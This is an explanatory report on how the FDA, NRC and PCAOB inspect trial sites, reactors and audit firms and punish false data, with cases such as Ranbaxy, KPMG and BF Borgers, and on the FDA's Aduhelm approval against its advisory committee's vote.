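PCAOB inspectors can read an auditor's work papers but not the client's own books. FDA and NRC inspectors have wider access and can compare what a company submitted with patients' charts at the hospital or working pumps at the reactor. At clinical trial sites, a shortage of inspectors limits these checks far more than the law does.

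### The legal right to inspect

Section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress clarified in 2022, gives the FDA its power to inspect. That power covers places that conduct a study for an application or that the sponsor uses in developing one, according to FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025). Inspectors can examine and copy records of how a study was run, its results and its analysis, and the site must give them access to the computer systems that hold them. Those systems often keep an audit trail, a log of who changed an entry and when, which can show that someone altered a blood pressure reading weeks after the visit. The FDA usually announces inspections so that the right staff and records will be there, but it can arrive unannounced if a warning might affect what inspectors find.

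The main rule for reactors, 10 CFR 50.70, requires licensees to let NRC inspectors examine their records, premises and activities. Resident inspectors, who work at the plant full time, get "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have met the plant's security and radiation rules. Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The licensee must also provide a rent-free private office for inspectors.

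An audit firm must register with the PCAOB to audit public companies, and by registering it accepts inspection. The firm's staff must hand over work papers and answer inspectors' questions. The firm knows inspectors are coming, but auditors must complete each file soon after signing the opinion, and they must date and explain anything they add later. The PCAOB recently shortened the deadline from 45 days to 14. Some auditors have broken these rules. In 2016 the PCAOB found that Deloitte's Brazilian firm had altered work papers before an inspection.

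A nuclear licensee that shuts inspectors out can lose its licence, and an audit firm that does the same can lose its registration. Refusing an FDA inspection is illegal in the United States, but the FDA has less power abroad. If a foreign hospital refuses, the agency's main recourse is to disregard the hospital's data.

The agencies also differ in whether they have to inspect at all. No law or regulation requires the FDA to inspect trial sites, according to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, requires the PCAOB to inspect audit firms on annual or three-year cycles. A small firm can still complete up to three years of audits between inspections. Because inspectors review only some of a firm's audits each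 time, a particular company's audit may go unexamined for much longer.

### Inside a trial site

The FDA inspects research through its Bioresearch Monitoring programme, which began in 1977. The programme covers sponsors, the contract research organisations that run trials for them, the ethics boards that approve trials, and the clinical investigators who treat the patients. Staff at the FDA's drug centre choose which sites to inspect, and field inspectors make the visits. GAO estimates that 77% of these inspections support the review of an application, so the research is usually over by the time the inspector arrives.

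Under FDA's instructions for inspecting sponsors, *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (2021), the drug centre should send the inspector background material such as the protocol, the forms used to record each patient's data, and line-by-line listings of the data. An inspector visiting a hospital works from similar material. Suppose the listing gives a patient's blood pressure at week 12 as 138 and shows no side effects. The inspector finds the original note of that reading and checks that the patient had an appointment that day, which can expose an altered or invented reading. The inspector also reads the rest of the chart for anything missing from the listing, such as an emergency admission that nobody reported to the sponsor.

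Inspectors also check that patients met the entry criteria and gave consent, and that the hospital can account for the drug it received. If a doctor wrote up a visit that never took place, the chart will be false too, so the inspector needs an outside record, such as a laboratory's log of blood samples.

At the end of the visit, the inspector lists any apparent violations on Form 483. The drug centre later classifies the inspection as needing no action, voluntary action or official action, such as a warning letter. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025), whose authors work at the FDA, covers 2,836 routine inspections from 2017 to 2023. Of these, 81.2% ended with no action, 18.5% with voluntary action and 0.3% with official action.

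Inspectors recommended official action in 26 cases, and the FDA's drug centre agreed in only eight. Many of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed found such reversals frustrating, and six felt that some of the people and organisations they inspected were not being held accountable. FDA officials replied that a site may later produce a missing document, or a vaguely worded protocol may allow what the inspector objected to.

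The classifications also understate how much inspections affect a drug's review. The FDA can exclude a site's data from its analysis without taking action against the site. A preliminary FDA analysis covered brand-name drug applications that had inspections between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. In 21% of them, reviewers recommended a step such as excluding data or asking for more information before the agency made its decision.

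The share of inspections that produced a Form 483 fell from 23.5% in 2017 to 10.4% in 2023. McGuire and colleagues suggest that electronic records and better training helped sites avoid or correct errors. Inspectors may also have become less likely to notice problems, since more than a fifth of them were new hires in 2023. As with the PCAOB's deficiency rates, the trend alone doesn't show whether the work improved or the inspections became weaker.

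When GAO reported in 2024, inspectors of generic drug studies could see that a laboratory had ignored its own protocol but usually could not cite it for a violation. These studies generally test whether the body absorbs the generic in the same way as the original drug, and the regulations for most of them did not specifically require researchers to follow the protocol or keep the study's records. The FDA could still consider such lapses when deciding whether to approve the drug. It had been planning to revise the regulations since 2020 but had postponed its proposal five times.

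### How many sites the FDA reaches

In fiscal 2023 the FDA had 102 inspectors for this work, and officials told GAO the agency needed about 220. The number of inspections had fallen by nearly half since its 2017 peak, partly because of the pandemic, and had not recovered by March 2023. Inspectors travel about half the time, and some left for better pay in industry. A new inspector can take up to a year to learn to handle basic domestic inspections alone, and two or three years for foreign ones.

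The most recent annual figures are in FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*. The agency finished classifying 1,076 inspections that year. Of these, 609 were of clinical investigators, down from 681 the year before. These totals include trials of vaccines and medical devices. The drug centre accounted for 395 of the 609.

The FDA inspected 1.2% of the trial sites behind applications approved in fiscal 2008, according to the inspector general of its parent department, HHS. Figures that FDA officials gave the Institute of Medicine in the late 1990s work out to almost the same share. The 2008 figure is still the best estimate, and it is hard to update because the FDA keeps no full list of trial sites. One of its databases has recorded more than 350,000 investigators since the 1990s, but even that is incomplete.

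For a typical brand-name drug, the FDA inspects three to five clinical investigators out of dozens or hundreds. If one site in a 100-site trial is inventing data and the agency picks four sites at random, it has a 4% chance of visiting that site. If five sites are inventing data, the chance of visiting at least one of them is 19%.

The agency therefore uses a software tool to rank the investigators in an application on 23 risk attributes, including how many patients they enrolled, how well the drug appeared to work at their site, how many patients died or had severe side effects, and any complaints. Staff then choose from the ranking. The inspector general found that, in practice, high enrollment was the main reason for picking a site. This makes sense because errors at a large site distort the result more. It also means the FDA checks a larger share of patients than of sites. If the four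 largest of 100 sites each enrolled 4% of the patients, inspecting them would cover 16% of the patients. The ranking is less likely to pick out a small site where someone invents unremarkable results.

Cochran, who ran the FDA office that carries out the inspections, describes the inspected sites in *Thousands of Sites, Less Than 100 Investigators* as a "representative sample". That is hard to reconcile with choosing sites by risk. If inspectors visit four of 100 sites, chosen for their size and risk, the results can't put a limit on the error rate among the other 96, as an auditor's random sample of payments could.

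### Trial sites abroad

According to GAO, about two-thirds of the investigators in a large group of recent brand-name drug applications worked outside the United States. But 71% of the inspections that McGuire and colleagues studied took place in the United States. On these figures, the FDA was roughly five times as likely to inspect an American site as a foreign one, although the two sources don't cover exactly the same applications. FDA officials said that domestic visits use inspectors' time more efficiently and that American data show how a drug performs alongside standard American care.

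About 85% of foreign inspections ended with no action, compared with 80% of domestic ones. But foreign sites generally have more time to tidy their records, because inspectors need clearance to enter the country and so give more notice.

The imbalance is greatest in China. The FDA carried out 46 clinical research inspections there between October 2011 and March 2023, compared with 730 in India, where many laboratories test generic drugs. By 2020 China was registering more trials each year than the United States, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. In August 2026, after three deaths in gene therapy trials in China, two members of Congress urged the FDA to reject Chinese data unless the agency had recently audited the trial site.

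On September 2, 2026, four senior FDA officials published *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026), which holds that the agency must be able to validate data wherever a trial takes place. FDA regulations allow it to refuse data it can't validate, including when someone has restricted or denied inspectors' access, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026). The officials promised more foreign inspections, including of early trials, and more openness about where inspectors have been kept out.

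The FDA already had the power to refuse data. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the regulations on foreign trials already provided for on-site inspection when the FDA thinks it necessary. The officials also complained of access "conditioned on agreements the FDA cannot execute", such as statements of geopolitical principle unrelated to the inspection. Still, before approving the cancer drug penpulimab in April 2025, the FDA was able to inspect three investigators in a trial conducted entirely in China. A senior official told BioSpace that the agency had since added inspectors at its China office.

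By refusing data, the FDA puts the pressure on the sponsor, which can run its trial somewhere else. Refusal does not help when the FDA has access to a site but no inspector to send.

### Audit papers in China

The PCAOB had inspectors available to review audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, but for more than a decade Chinese authorities stopped it from inspecting them fully. The authorities treated inspection by a foreign regulator as a matter of national sovereignty and argued that audit papers might contain state secrets. Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept selling shares in New York with opinions from auditors whose work the PCAOB could not check.

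The audit firms faced conflicting demands from two governments, so punishing them would not have settled the matter. In December 2020, after the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted inventing sales, Congress instead put pressure on the companies being audited. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened this to two years. In December 2021, the PCAOB formally declared that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which put well over a hundred companies at risk of losing their American listings.

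In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete work papers and interview the auditors. To test the agreement, the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they reviewed eight audits by two firms and found seven deficient. It withdrew its declaration in December 2022, then continued inspecting in 2023 and 2024 without reinstating the declaration. Access still depends on the Chinese government's consent. If the authorities obstruct inspectors again, the PCAOB can immediately issue a new declaration, which would start the two-year count towards a trading ban.

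### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC oversees far fewer sites than the FDA, so it can keep inspectors at all of them. It began posting resident inspectors to reactors in the late 1970s and extended the programme after the Three Mile Island accident. A plant usually has at least two. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, attend planning meetings, watch tests and walk through the equipment rooms. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices also visit to check things such as fire protection.

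Inspectors on site can see things that the paperwork leaves out. A test record may show that an emergency pump started on time but not that a mechanic had greased it an hour earlier. The NRC calls this preconditioning, and it weakens the evidence because nobody will service the pump just before a real accident. A resident inspector may also notice an unreported leak, or a valve that is closed when the drawings show it open. The licensee's accident calculations assume that the equipment matches the drawings, and the NRC's own calculations usually start from the same description of the plant.

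Resident inspectors still miss things. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The plant had resident inspectors, but the agency acted on a tip. Two inspectors can't watch a plant around the clock, and people tend to behave better when an inspector walks in, which is one reason to forbid staff from warning each other that one is coming. Inspectors who work beside the same people for years may also become reluctant to criticise them, so the NRC normally moves residents after seven years at most.

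### Inspecting from a distance

When the pandemic stopped most travel in 2020, the FDA began remote regulatory assessments, in which staff request documents, hold video meetings or ask for a live video tour. It completed 140 in 2021 and about 70 in 2024, none of which in 2024 were of clinical investigators. The FDA does not consider these assessments equivalent to on-site inspections. Since the end of 2022 it has been able to require a site to send documents before or instead of an inspection, but a site can still decline to take part by video.

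None of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed preferred inspecting remotely, and nine preferred to go in person. Seven said that getting and reading the documents could take as long as a visit, or longer. Some pointed out that a site could edit or create documents between receiving a request and answering it. An inspector on site can see a chart within minutes of asking for it, and can also open the next one on the shelf.

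Two of the inspectors thought remote checks could suit ethics boards, which keep a standard set of documents that the FDA can request all at once. Audits also suit remote inspection, because the auditor's file is usually electronic and should already be complete when the inspector asks for it. The PCAOB did much of its work remotely during the pandemic.

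## What happens to a company that submits false data?

Most violations that inspectors find are mistakes, which a company can usually resolve by explaining what went wrong and fixing it. Regulators punish deliberate falsehood more severely, but they first have to show that someone lied, which can take years.

### From a written observation to a ban

A site that receives a Form 483, the inspector's list of apparent violations, normally has 15 working days to reply. According to FDA figures, 484 of the 609 inspections of clinical investigators in fiscal 2024 ended with no action. Another 110 ended with voluntary action, which leaves the site to correct the problem itself, and 15 led to official action such as a warning letter.

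Besides excluding the site's data, the FDA can move to disqualify an investigator who has repeatedly or deliberately broken the rules or submitted false information. It sends the investigator its evidence and offers a chance to explain, followed by a hearing. A disqualified investigator can no longer receive experimental drugs or run trials that support an application. The FDA also checks whether applications that used the investigator's data are still adequately supported without it. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and the FDA can bar people convicted of certain drug-related crimes from working for drug companies.

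Doctors who read about the trial in a journal may never hear of any of this. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, examined the problem in a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015. He collected FDA documents on inspections between 1998 and 2013 that had found violations serious enough for official action, and tried to match them to published trials. The FDA had blacked out so many names that he could identify only 57. A trial could have several kinds of violation:

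| Violation | Trials (of 57) |
|---|---|
| Departures from the protocol | 42 (74%) |
| Inadequate or inaccurate records | 35 (61%) |
| Failures in patient safety, oversight or consent | 30 (53%) |
| False information | 22 (39%) |
| Poor reporting of side effects | 14 (25%) |

These trials produced 78 journal articles, and only three mentioned the violations. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged them. His sample can't show how common misconduct is, because he started from trials with known violations. A single bad site may hardly affect a large trial's result, but in one trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, inspectors found serious faults at half of the 16 sites they visited, and the FDA judged the whole trial unreliable. The article about the trial did not mention this.

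### The Application Integrity Policy

The FDA's harshest measure short of going to court came out of a scandal over generic drugs in the late 1980s. FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991) reports that investigators found four FDA employees had taken illegal payments from generic drug companies and eleven companies had falsified data. The agency concluded that a company caught lying in some applications might have lied in others.

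Under its Application Integrity Policy, the FDA stops scientific review of a company's affected applications until it has established whether the data are reliable. It can make an exception where continuing is clearly in the interest of public health. If an application contains fraudulent data, the agency ordinarily rejects it or withdraws the approval, even if the company offers good data to replace them. The company has to file a new application that identifies the false parts of the old one, and its chief executive or another senior official has to certify that the new one is true.

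To regain the FDA's trust, the company must remove everyone involved from authority over FDA matters and hire outside consultants to search for other wrongdoing. The FDA should receive the consultants' reports at the same time as the company. The FDA then inspects the company again, looking for positive evidence that its data are reliable.

The FDA rarely goes this far. Its *Application Integrity Policy List*, last revised in December 2021, contains eleven firms, five of which are out of business. The agency last added a firm in 2011.

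### Ranbaxy

One of the eleven is Ranbaxy, an Indian company that became the sixth-largest seller of generic drugs in the United States. In *Dirty medicine* (2013), the journalist Katherine Eban pieced together what happened from more than 1,000 confidential company documents and from interviews with employees and regulators.

In August 2004, Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, learned that the World Health Organization had found apparently fabricated tests at a laboratory Ranbaxy used, with identical results for different patients. Kumar asked an engineer, Dinesh Thakur, to compare the company's own data with what it had told regulators. Thakur's team found that Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000. Employees described passing off small laboratory batches as the larger ones that the FDA requires. They also described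 testing the brand-name drug in place of Ranbaxy's copy, which ensured that the results would match the original.

Kumar told a committee of the board that more than 200 products in over 40 countries had partly fabricated data. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling regulators. The directors did not back him, and he resigned within two days. Thakur left in April 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August.

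FDA inspectors had visited Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in December 2004 and found nothing wrong. They returned in February 2006 with Thakur's information. The agency had given almost three months' notice, and Thakur warned that managers were at the plant producing documents for the inspectors to see. Even so, the inspectors found that staff routinely threw away raw data and that the chambers for testing shelf life were full of samples with no log of what they were. The FDA and the Justice Department then took seven years to work through the available sanctions:

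- In June 2006 the FDA sent a warning letter and refused to consider new applications for drugs made at Paonta Sahib.
- In February 2007 federal agents searched Ranbaxy's American headquarters.
- In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of 30 drugs from Paonta Sahib and another plant, Dewas.
- In February 2009 it applied the Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib.
- In January 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. It had to withdraw applications containing false data, pay for outside audits and set up an office of data reliability.
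- In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013).

The government found that Ranbaxy had backdated tests and submitted results for which no samples existed, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. Prosecutors did not claim that the drugs had harmed anyone. When it invoked the integrity policy, FDA (2009) said it had no evidence that drugs linked to the plant failed their quality specifications. Yet Eban reports that FDA's own tests had shown Ranbaxy's acne drug Sotret breaking down long before its expiry date. Ranbaxy later admitted selling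 adulterated drugs, including Sotret.

Ranbaxy kept selling other drugs throughout, because the FDA applied the policy to only one of the company's several plants. Ranbaxy had been the first to apply to sell a generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which entitled it to six months without other generic competitors. The application named an Indian plant that the FDA had since blacklisted, so the FDA let Ranbaxy switch production to an American one. The FDA approved the generic in November 2011, and Ranbaxy sold $600 million of it in six months.

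Prosecutors charged no Ranbaxy executives. Malvinder Singh, chief executive from 2006, and his brother sold their shares to the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo for $2 billion in 2008, so Daiichi Sankyo owned most of Ranbaxy when it was fined. An arbitration tribunal later ordered the sellers to compensate Daiichi Sankyo for concealing the investigations.

Ranbaxy's losses continued after the plea. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* shows that the agency barred two more Indian plants, Mohali in 2013 and Toansa in 2014, from making drugs for the American market. The agency also revoked its tentative approvals of Ranbaxy's versions of the stomach drug Nexium and the antiviral Valcyte, and neither version reached the market. Sun Pharma, which had bought Ranbaxy, agreed to pay $485 million to settle claims that the flawed applications had kept competitors out, according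 to Policy & Medicine's *Sun Pharma Reaches $485 Million Settlement Over Alleged Anticompetitive Behavior* (2022).

### When the laboratory is at fault

Many companies send their tests to the same contract laboratories, so one dishonest laboratory can make the evidence unreliable for products from dozens of companies. In March 2025 the FDA rejected all the in vitro studies (tests done outside the body) from Raptim Research, a laboratory in Navi Mumbai. Some of the studies measured how much of a drug passes through donated human skin. Skin varies from donor to donor, but the FDA found nearly identical results in supposedly different studies.

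The FDA told generic drug applicants to repeat the work at another laboratory and to reply within 30 days. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Finds Significant Bioequivalence Concerns in Raptim Studies*, the FDA concluded that Raptim had "created and caused the submission of falsified in vitro data". The FDA could notice the repetition more easily than any sponsor because it receives studies from many of a laboratory's customers and can compare them. It was still slow to act. The inspections took place between 2019 and 2023, and the FDA rejected the data almost two years after Raptim answered its Form 483.

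Doubts about another Indian laboratory, Synapse Labs, led European regulators to review more than 400 medicines. They recommended suspending those that lacked other adequate evidence of matching the original drug, but national authorities could delay this for up to two years for critically important medicines (ECA Academy's *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*). The FDA left affected drugs on the market but downgraded their ratings (Citeline's *US FDA Deems Synapse’s Clinical Trials ‘Unacceptable’*). Pharmacists generally can't substitute a lower-rated drug for the brand-name version without asking the doctor. The drug's sponsor may have done nothing dishonest, but it still has to pay for new studies.

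### False information about a reactor

Under 10 CFR 50.9, all information a licensee gives the NRC, and all records the NRC requires it to keep, must be complete and accurate in all material respects. An honest mistake can break this rule. The licensee must also tell the NRC within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public safety, even if no other rule requires a report.

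A companion rule, 10 CFR 50.5, covers individuals. An employee or contractor may not deliberately cause a licensee to break the NRC's rules, or deliberately submit information they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the agency. The NRC can ban an offender from nuclear work, typically for several years, in addition to any financial penalty on the employer.

The NRC normally starts with a notice of violation, graded from severity level IV (least serious) to level I (most serious). It can add fines of more than $300,000 per violation per day, or change, suspend or revoke the licence. Its Office of Investigations looks into possible deliberate violations and can refer them to prosecutors. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution over false statements to the NRC.

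NRC's *EA-96-299* (1998), the agency's letter to the Maine Yankee plant, illustrates how hard it is to prove intent. The plant's licensee had to calculate the effects of small pipe breaks of up to 0.7 square feet, but its computer model became unstable and stopped at 0.35. The licensee decided it had already found the worst break, at 0.15 square feet, although its previous model had put the worst one at about 0.5. The Office of Investigations considered the violations wilful. NRC staff disagreed and attributed them to poor judgement, partly because the licensee's technical report openly showed where the calculation had stopped.

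The NRC had ordered the plant to cut its power in January 1996. Later analysis showed that the missing calculations would not have changed the plant's operating limits. The agency graded the violations at level II and considered a substantial fine, but imposed none because the plant had closed permanently and the managers had been replaced. In 1986 an employee had also knowingly given the NRC a wrong figure for the capacity of a steam valve. The NRC called this violation wilful but did not cite it, partly because it was so old.

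### False accounts and false audits

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, as far as they know, each annual and quarterly report contains no material falsehood and its accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for internal controls and confirm that they have told the auditor about any serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to twenty years and $5 million for doing so wilfully.

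Certification makes it harder for executives to blame their accountants, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executives knew. The first chief executive tried under the law was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and several testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

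Auditors can submit false evidence too. In May 2024 the SEC charged BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm with hundreds of public-company clients, with a fraud that affected more than 1,500 filings. Staff had copied the previous year's work papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million, and the SEC permanently banned both from auditing public companies. Clients had to find new auditors immediately, and many had to pay for earlier years to be audited again.

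KPMG tried to mislead its inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, former PCAOB employees who had joined the firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff reviewed some of those audits and revised the work papers after the firm had signed its opinions. Inspectors would then have seen better files than the firm normally produced, so their results would have been a poor guide to its other audits. A KPMG partner reported the leak in 2017, and the firm told the regulators. Prosecutors charged six people. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC $50 million, about 0.5% of its annual US revenue, for this and for cheating by its auditors on training exams.

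### Do the penalties deter?

A company that cares only about money will cheat if it expects to gain more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. If false data would earn it $100 million and it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to deter it. A long delay before the penalty weakens the threat further.

A careful forger probably has a low chance of being caught. Ranbaxy passed an inspection in December 2004, while its executives knew of widespread fabrication, and failed one fourteen months later because someone had told the inspectors where to look. The FDA doubted work that Cetero Research, a Houston laboratory, did from April 2005 to June 2010, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA Notifies Pharmaceutical Companies that Studies Conducted by Cetero Research*. Rewarding informants can make detection more likely.

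Ranbaxy's $500 million settlement was less than its first six months of generic Lipitor sales. The comparison is rough, because sales are not profits and Ranbaxy made the drug at a plant outside the fraud investigation. But the company had more than $1 billion in American sales in 2012, and it could survive a settlement of that size.

Losing the regulator's trust can cost more, because it also affects products with honest data. After the FDA applied its integrity policy to Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant, the company had to prove that the plant's data were genuine before the agency would review them, and its shares fell 18%. Delay is especially expensive for a generic drug company. According to Eban, the first company to challenge a patent successfully can charge up to 80% of the brand-name price for six months, after which competition can push the price down to about 5%. A company that misses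 those months may lose most of what the drug would have earned.

Losing credibility hurts an audit firm even more, because clients pay for an opinion that investors will believe. Clients began leaving Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, before a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The court fined it $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had stopped auditing long before then.

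Regulators find it hard to use this threat against a company that the public depends on. BF Borgers was small enough to close. The PCAOB could in theory have ended KPMG's registration, but hundreds of large companies would have needed a new auditor, with only three other firms of similar size to choose from. The FDA's exception for public health and Europe's two-year delay for critical medicines exist for the same reason.

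Personal liability avoids this difficulty, because a regulator can ban or prosecute a manager without closing the plant. The Ranbaxy emails contain a hint that it works. An executive responsible for Europe objected to a plan to file false data, telling colleagues, "I do not intend spending a stint in a European prison".

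## What do outside expert committees add, and what happens when they are overruled?

Reviewers and inspectors work for the regulator, under its managers and deadlines. An advisory committee is a panel of outside experts who consider the evidence on an application and give their opinion, usually in public. The FDA can generally choose whether to consult one, but Congress requires the NRC to consult its committee before licensing a new reactor. Neither agency has to follow the advice.

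### How an FDA committee works

The FDA has several dozen committees for fields such as cancer drugs, neurology and vaccines. They took their current form under a 1972 law on the government's use of outside experts, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Most members are academic doctors, scientists and statisticians, and a consumer representative often joins them.

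Members count as part-time government employees while they serve, so federal conflict-of-interest law applies to them. They have to disclose their shares, grants and consulting fees. They can't take part in a decision that would affect their own finances unless the FDA grants a waiver, for instance because it needs their expertise. Drug committees also used to include a nonvoting industry representative. In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, moved to take drug company employees off the committees, though they could still attend. Strict rules can exclude the people who know a type of drug best, because they have often worked with the companies that make it.

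Before a meeting, committee members receive briefing documents that summarise the evidence, normally one from the company and one from FDA reviewers. At the meeting, both sides present their case and answer the committee's questions, and patients and other members of the public can speak. The committee then votes on questions the FDA has written, and members explain their votes.

Committee members don't reanalyse the patient-level data, so they rely on what the company and the FDA show them. In 2003, for example, a committee backed the antibiotic Ketek without knowing of serious doubts about the integrity of one of the drug's trials. Members mainly contribute judgement and awkward questions. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told KFF Health News that experts may ask something that neither the company nor the FDA had thought of.

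### Two identical trials with different results

The best-known case of the FDA approving a drug after its committee had rejected the evidence is aducanumab, an antibody that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It clears plaques of the protein beta-amyloid from the brain. These plaques are a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease, but researchers had long disagreed about whether removing them would help patients.

In 2015 Biogen began two phase 3 trials of identical design, Study 301 and Study 302. Each compared a low dose, a high dose and a placebo in people with early Alzheimer's. The primary endpoint was the change in score on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. An independent committee assessed whether the trials could still succeed, using data up to December 2018, when about half the patients' results were available. Both trials looked futile, and Biogen stopped them in March 2019.

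The trials had kept collecting data in the meantime, and the larger dataset gave different results. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo, a statistically significant difference. The placebo group declined by less than 2 points, so the drug appeared to slow the disease by about a fifth. In Study 301, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.83). These results appear in an internal FDA council's minutes, which two congressional committees published in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a collection of FDA documents.

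FDA neurology staff believed that the futility forecast was wrong because it assumed the drug would work about equally well in both trials. They attributed Study 301's failure partly to dosing. Aducanumab can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, especially in people with a gene variant called APOE ε4, so carriers at first received a lower dose. Biogen later raised their dose to the full 10 milligrams per kilogram, but Study 301 had enrolled more of its patients by then, so fewer of its carriers received a long course at the full dose. When staff compared patients in each trial who had received more than eight uninterrupted full doses with similar patients on placebo, the drug appeared to help about equally in both trials. A few patients in Study 301's high-dose group also got worse unusually fast.

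FDA statisticians, including the statistical reviewer Tristan Massie, found this unconvincing. If dose was the explanation, patients who received more of the drug should have done better, and often they didn't. Among patients who enrolled after the change, the low dose did better than the high dose in Study 302, and the two doses did about equally well in Study 301. People without the gene variant had received the full dose from the start, yet they generally benefited less than carriers. Massie also reported that leaving out three of the four patients who declined fastest did not change the result of Study 301, although the neurology staff had other analyses in which outliers mattered more.

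The statisticians also objected to a calculation by FDA pharmacologists, who had concluded that such a pattern of favourable results was extremely unlikely to be luck. They said the pharmacologists had given the trials' secondary endpoints more importance after the results were known. Under Study 302's plan, testing of the secondary endpoints should have stopped once the low dose failed. According to the statisticians, adding endpoints in this way can make the evidence look stronger even if the drug has almost no effect on them.

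A simpler problem is that the case for approval relied on the successful trial. If a sponsor runs two trials of a useless drug and can rely on whichever passes, the chance of passing by luck rises from 2.5% to about 5% (1 − 0.975²). The neurology staff's explanation may have been right, but they found it by searching the data after the trials had ended. A third trial that gave everyone the full dose could have tested it.

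### The joint briefing document

In May 2019 Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the new data with Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neurology reviews, at a conference in Philadelphia. The next month the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, describes at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them over the following year. Nobody knows the full number, because the FDA did not keep a complete record. Biogen took the notes at many of the meetings.

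Dunn thought Study 302 might be "a home run". Massie told fellow statisticians at an internal meeting in September 2019 that the evidence did not meet the legal standard. From about October, the neurology staff stopped inviting the statisticians to the working group. That month the FDA told Biogen that the evidence pointed towards full approval, nine months before the company finished submitting its application.

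The FDA and Biogen then wrote a single briefing document for the advisory committee. Only the FDA's cancer office had used joint documents before, nine times, and staff there said they would hesitate to use one when FDA reviewers disagreed. The statisticians first learned of the plan when they received a draft, two or three days before their comments were due. In October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into the company's part of the document. Massie's review went into the second appendix, starting on page 246.

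The committee met on November 6, 2020. Dunn opened with a strong case for approval, and Massie presented his objections. The members voted on whether it was reasonable to treat Study 302 as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. Several complained that the briefing document had favoured the arguments for approval.

The joint document therefore did not persuade the committee. Massie's review was in the appendix, and the members could question him directly. Without the meeting, the public might not have learned before the decision that the FDA's reviewers disagreed.

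### The switch to accelerated approval

The FDA went on considering full approval for another five months. On March 31 and April 7, 2021, its internal council of senior officials discussed the evidence, and most agreed with the outside committee that it was insufficient. Most recommended a third trial. One pointed out that a mistaken approval could lead millions of patients to take a drug that did nothing and might harm them. Another senior official suggested accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant if a drug's effect on a substitute measure is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The council did not discuss the idea further.

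Within three weeks, the FDA's drug centre had taken up the suggestion, using the removal of amyloid plaque as the substitute measure. At a meeting on April 26, senior officials including Richard Pazdur, the head of cancer drug reviews, supported accelerated approval. The director of biostatistics dissented, saying there was not enough evidence for any kind of approval. The FDA approved the drug on June 7 and gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete a trial to confirm that it helped patients.

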